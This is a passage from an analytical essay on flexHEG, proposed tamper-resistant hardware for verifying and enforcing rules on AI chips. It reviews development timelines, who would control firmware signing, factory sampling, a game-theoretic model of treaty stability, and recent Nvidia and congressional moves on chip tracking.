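The forecasting essay bases its tamper-proof estimate on a table in the CNAS report that matches defenses to attackers of increasing hostility. The table gives four to eight years, and the essay subtracts one year for progress since January 2024. CNAS's own summary gives a shorter range, 18 months to four years, which appears to cover tamper-proofing as well as tamper-evidence. The longer range may be for full protection against an openly hostile state, and the shorter one for a first usable version.

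The essay's deployment figures are also loose. Its author calculates that new production would match the world's existing stock of AI computing in about 1.4 years if that stock keeps growing by 65 percent a year. The author raises this to three to five years to allow for slower manufacturing, delivery and installation, so most of the figure is judgment. For the tamper-evident retrofit, the essay adds development time to Petrie and Aarne's two to four years, for a total of three to eight. Their figure seems to include development already, in which case the essay's total is too long. The author presents all these estimates as feasible under good conditions, not as likely, and adds about a year for governments to write the policies first.

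None of these estimates includes a separate figure for production under international supervision, which rival states would want before trusting the devices. Petrie and Aarne offer only a general guide, citing reports that a major new chip architecture takes about three years from design to rollout.

In April 2025, they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using that hardware when much more powerful AI arrived. A retrofit taking two to four years from then would have been ready between 2027 and 2029, so only the fastest would have met the goal. A version built into new chips would have arrived between about 2029 and 2033, even if a manufacturer had started at once.

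Money was another constraint. Petrie and Aarne describe a research program costing $10 million to $100 million, divided among the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a system for recording computations and software to check them against the rules. Their estimates for these parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system. The 2024 funding round was less than half of the low cost estimate. Scher and Thiergart hoped for a retrofit in less than two years, but they assumed far more political support than that funding reflected.

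Ansari sees another deadline, because governments can require new features in AI chips only while a few firms in a few countries make nearly all the advanced ones. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, and expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. Work starting in April 2026 would therefore have little or no time to spare.

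### What the authors concede

Petrie and colleagues accept much of the case against a fully automatic device. Their report came out a year before Ansari's taxonomy, so they were correcting their own earlier vision rather than replying to Ansari. The August 2024 memo had promised a system that would not need chip registries, location tracking or "even human inspections". Eight months later, they wrote in an appendix to the main report that early versions would probably need occasional inspections in practice.

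The appendix gives two main reasons. First, a chip often cannot determine whether a computation is allowed, because it cannot measure a user's intentions or a model's safety. Second, relying on the device alone would mean trusting its checks, update system and physical defenses to be almost flawless. Petrie and colleagues consider that much trust implausible for a technology that has not been widely used. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are and who owns them, so they need the registry after all.

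This concession makes flexHEG easier to build but less distinctive. If inspectors have to visit anyway, a government could consider the simpler recording devices and neutral data center that Harack and colleagues suggest. FlexHEG would still protect secrets better, because an inspector could examine its casing without seeing the owner's code or data.

Petrie and colleagues propose developing flexHEG in stages. Early systems could combine existing confidential computing with a modified network controller, and rely on locks, seals, sensors and cameras for physical security. If the sensors detected a break-in, the system could wipe its memory and the data it needs to start up. Using these systems in ordinary data centers would expose faults before any treaty depended on the design. Once governments wanted an agreement, experts from each side could review the design documents and take sample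 devices apart to check that they matched the documents. Inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work would continue alongside flexHEG, partly in case it was not ready in time.

They also concede that readers who think the danger is too close for such a slow project, or who find flexHEG excessive, may be right. They argue for starting anyway because better hardware security would be useful even if flexHEG came late, for example in protecting AI models from theft.

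Cryptographic proof without special hardware would avoid the problem of tampering, but it still takes a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving which model produced an answer takes about 72 times the normal computation per chip. FlashProve is not a response to flexHEG, and it does not cover training.

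### What engineers have built

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of a flexHEG prototype in November 2024, the same month as the research grants. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, and they are difficult to fake without physical changes. But measuring a chip is much easier than controlling everything that enters and leaves it, or protecting the equipment from a government.

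By early 2026, according to the same essay, there were "no active flexHEG projects" and progress seemed to have stalled. It attributes this to high costs and weak incentives to adopt the technology. It also describes two grant recipients still working on parts of the problem. TamperSec was developing physical protection that could be added to existing servers, and Earendil was working on a way to destroy hardware instantly if someone tampered with it. Work on a complete flexHEG may therefore have stopped while work on its enclosure continued. According to the essay, there was little public information about how secure either product was.

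Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. If so, the hope expressed in the memo for the end of 2025 was not met, since the memo's standard was a chip whose rules even highly sophisticated tampering could not bypass. The memo had rated the design's components between levels 2 and 6 on the readiness scale, with a target of level 7 or above for all of them.

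Petrie has since worked on a different approach, which Ansari describes, that would scatter thousands of tiny off-switches across the AI chip itself. Each switch would disable a piece of circuitry the chip needs unless the switch regularly received a valid license. An attacker would have to defeat many switches instead of one guarantee processor. Ten thousand switches of at most 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

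Ansari doubts that switches so small would have room for adequate protection against physical attack, and notes that no single enclosure would surround them. The switches would also have to be built into the chip from the start, which rules out the quick retrofit that Petrie and Aarne had hoped for. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured or attacked this design either.

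## Who would control the rules and who would install the hardware

Petrie's scattered off-switches would need someone to issue the licenses, and any flexHEG that blocks computations would need someone to write its rules. Those people would have power over the chips even if nobody broke into one. The proposal also needs a company willing to build the hardware and a customer or government that wants it.

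### How signatures become control

During assembly, the manufacturer loads each guarantee processor with the public keys that the processor will use to check signatures on new firmware. Whoever holds the matching private keys can change what the chip is allowed to do. If the firmware expires every three months, they can also stop the chip by not signing new firmware.

| Who signs | What this makes possible | Main danger |
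|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | Proving claims to others, or locking the chips into rules for a fixed period | The owner can stop cooperating whenever no commitment is in force |
| One government | Enforcing export controls or national law, including against a single company | The government can favor its own firms or punish opponents |
| A quorum of states | A shared ruleset that no member can rewrite alone | Deadlock, or several members combining against one |

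Aarne and Petrie explore the quorum in the most detail. In their basic design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the rules. This makes it hard for one state to write rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the state least worried about a new risk block a rule change to address it.

When old rules expire, a state with a veto could threaten to let every chip shut down unless the others gave in. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. But in a group of three, two states could form a majority and threaten to withhold the extension from the third. If one state's signature were enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. Chips could prove which version they were running, but the state might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit.

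Voting would not remove the problem. If a change needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. For example, a state would need four votes to block a change that requires seven of ten. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would restore their veto.

In the most dangerous case, a state finds a security flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules, then vetoes the repair by refusing to sign it. That state would then be the only one able to ignore the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to important states.

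### Protecting owners from the rule-makers

Petrie and colleagues themselves raise the main political objections, that a global system for controlling computing could invite abuse and that states might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty. Their main answer is to require several states' approval. For licenses, they suggest that a permit from any one of several governments could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners well, but it would also let one friendly government keep a violator's chips running.

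Dalrymple wanted a stronger protection, a ruleset that limits what later rulesets can contain. Petrie and his co-authors, who include Dalrymple, consider this infeasible for early devices. To forbid an update that makes chips report to the authorities, for example, designers would need a formal language for rules and an exact definition of such reporting. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Even then, the rule-makers would have to agree to limit their own future choices.

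One simpler limit is a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. Designers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or force owners to install a security patch. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had banned most large computations after a disaster and was gradually adding exceptions.

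Using flexHEG only for verification avoids most of these problems. The owner knows what the device is proving and can refuse to prove it. A government could still punish the refusal, so this protects owners from secret control but not from legal pressure. Petrie and colleagues now think verification without forced updates, perhaps with voluntary commitments, comes closest to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea.

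Voluntary commitments don't require a global rule-maker. Two states could take turns locking small groups of chips into the same rules, so that neither risked much at each step. They could also promise to renew each commitment well before it expired, so that each would have warning if the other planned to leave. This seems to be the paper's best answer on sovereignty, but it depends on a tamper-proof device with no hidden way to escape the commitment.

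Another protection is a baseline ruleset, which grants permissions that nobody can revoke. A chip whose license had expired could still do any work in a small, poorly connected cluster, or run models that the authorities had once approved as safe. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline, or withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous. A country limited to the baseline could use AI but not develop leading models, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept that indefinitely. They expect early devices to lack a baseline ruleset.

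### Trusting the factory

Harack, Ansari and Ilhan all warn about hidden flaws in chips. Aarne and Petrie share the concern, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic standard for generating random numbers. Publishing a design helps experts look for such flaws, but they could still miss a subtle one. Physical defenses are especially hard to check because engineers have no mathematical proof that they work. Aarne and Petrie therefore want experts from rival states to justify each design choice to one another.

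If rivals could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs inside each other, which would add cost and complexity.

A sound design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and taking some apart to examine the chips in detail. If a saboteur slips n bad devices into production and inspectors sample a share p, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

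1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of sampling at least one bad device is about 10 percent if there are 100 of them, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and over 99 percent if there are 5,000. (Their footnote mislabels this as the chance of sampling none.)

Inspectors might also sample a bad device without recognizing it. Aarne and Petrie would let laboratories use the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. If laboratories imaged one sampled device in ten, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Sampling therefore works best against a saboteur who needs enough compromised devices to train a large forbidden model. It offers little protection against theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough to steal it. Aarne and Petrie would also add guards and cameras in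 factories, and assign devices to customers at random so that a saboteur could not count on receiving the bad ones.

An earlier critique of hardware mechanisms also applies to flexHEG. In an April 2024 essay on the RAND and CNAS proposals, security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that breaking such a mechanism must require separate effort for each chip. If one software bug opens every device, the attack takes little effort, and the defender has trouble repairing chips that the adversary already holds. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would help only with devices that the attacker had not yet taken over.

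### Would two rivals keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether two rival blocs would keep to a flexHEG agreement. Each can cooperate or secretly break the rules to get ahead in AI. Once one side detects cheating, both race without limits. Each side values the agreement at 1 and values either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0.

Let V be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating then has an expected value of V × (1 − d) × q. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

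V × (1 − d) × q < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement holds if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win:

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning (q) is below |
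|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

A side that cheats first should have at least an even chance against an equal rival, so the agreement in the last row would fail. Aarne and Petrie estimate that V would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. By choosing 1.5, they assume that states are fairly content with what they have.

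The appendix also gives the wrong condition for an agreement to hold however likely the cheater is to win. It has d > 1/V, but setting q to 1 in the model's own inequality gives d > 1 − 1/V. The two agree only when V is 2. If V is 5, the printed condition requires a chance of catastrophe above 20 percent, but the correct one requires more than 80 percent. The main text gives the value of winning as at least 1.5, but it should be at most 1.5, as in the appendix. Neither mistake changes the 74 percent result.

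Some of the model's assumptions favor cooperation. It treats defeat by a rival and destruction by AI as equally bad, although Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 61 percent. The model also assumes that cooperation removes the major risks completely.

A state that is already ahead has less reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. With V at 1.5, and without concessions from the weaker side, that would require a chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, which is higher than in their main example. Mutual racing can also be stable in this game, so showing that an agreement could last doesn't explain how rivals would reach one.

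The model gives a reason to prefer verification to enforcement. If an agreement relies on verification, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects cheating, which limits the cheater's lead. Under an enforced ruleset, the honest side might have to break into its own chips first. But verification leaves both sides with unrestricted chips, which they could turn to dangerous uses as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie still judge verification likely to be more stable than enforcement, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

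### From a security product to a mandate

Petrie and colleagues expected companies to want much of the technology before any treaty existed. AI developers need to protect their models from theft, and confidential computing already meets part of that need. Export controls would increase demand because buyers abroad could use the same features to prove they had kept to the terms of a sale. Governments could then require the hardware in sensitive data centers, and a later treaty could build on hardware already in use.

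This path relied partly on the AI Diffusion Framework, US export rules issued in January 2025. From 2026, the framework would have required extensive security measures in some foreign data centers running export-controlled models. In May 2025, a month after the date on the flexHEG reports, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. This removed the path's most specific source of government demand.

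Ammann and Dalrymple made a broader commercial case in their 2025 essay for IFP, a Washington think tank. They compared AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not check how far a car had traveled. Verification would let developers prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing the model to an auditor, and let customers check that they were getting the model they had paid for. It could also let the United States export chips more widely, with guarantees about how buyers used them.

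They nevertheless think companies are unlikely to build the technology themselves, because no firm has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. They propose a three-year program of about $30 million, roughly seven times the 2024 grants, to produce a mature prototype and open specifications for industry. The commercial benefits might help sell a finished device, but on this account someone other than the companies would have to pay to develop it.

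Companies can also meet some of the demand without flexHEG. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the security company OPAQUE that keeps a model encrypted until the customer's computers prove that they meet agreed conditions. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, so it needed no new chip. The system cannot detect when an attacker is using a key extracted from the hardware, the kind of weakness a secure enclosure is meant to address. Customers who accept that risk have little reason to wait for flexHEG.

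*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* draws a similar conclusion from chipmakers' behavior, arguing that they would have invested more in tamper protection if the commercial incentives were strong. The essay gives a personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, dropping to about 15 percent without government action or cooperation among allies.

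### What chipmakers and Congress have done

No chipmaker is known to have committed to building flexHEG. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has opposed one of its possible functions. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. A government-imposed operating license would conflict with his position much more than verification the owner chooses would.

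Nvidia has become more willing to track where chips are. It first offered location checks as an option. On November 30, 2026, it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal travel times. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 150 kilometers away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the research center CSET for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, and notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

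Location checks do much less than flexHEG would. They can help reveal that a chip has moved, but they don't show what it is computing, stop a forbidden training run or put the chip in a secure enclosure. Nvidia also runs the software itself, so there are no flexible rules agreed among several states.

Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by checking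 their location or by monitoring inventories.

The part of the bill most relevant to flexHEG has received less attention. PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, describes a one-year government study of tamper prevention and workload verification, after which the Commerce Department could require additional protections within two years. It is unclear whether negotiators kept this provision. If they did, it could create some of the demand that the Diffusion Framework no longer provides, though the department could also decide that no further protections are appropriate.

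Industry groups have resisted even the simpler requirement. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Location checks may therefore be more feasible than the industry's public statements suggest, but this is little evidence that flexHEG is feasible, because it is far harder to build.

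The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that compulsory location checks would give attackers new ways into American chips. The concern would be greater for a guarantee processor that could read all of a chip's traffic and block its work. Petrie and colleagues would answer with an open design and outside testing, but a government doesn't get either just by ordering companies to add a feature.

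An export mandate could also make flexHEG harder to turn into an international system. Aarne and Petrie note that a device enforcing one country's export controls doesn't need other countries' trust. An international system would need it, and a rival would have good reason to distrust hardware that the US government had required and an American company had built. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Rohlf had warned that buyers would turn to chips without such controls if they could get them. The US government cannot require a guarantee processor in chips that China designs and makes for itself.
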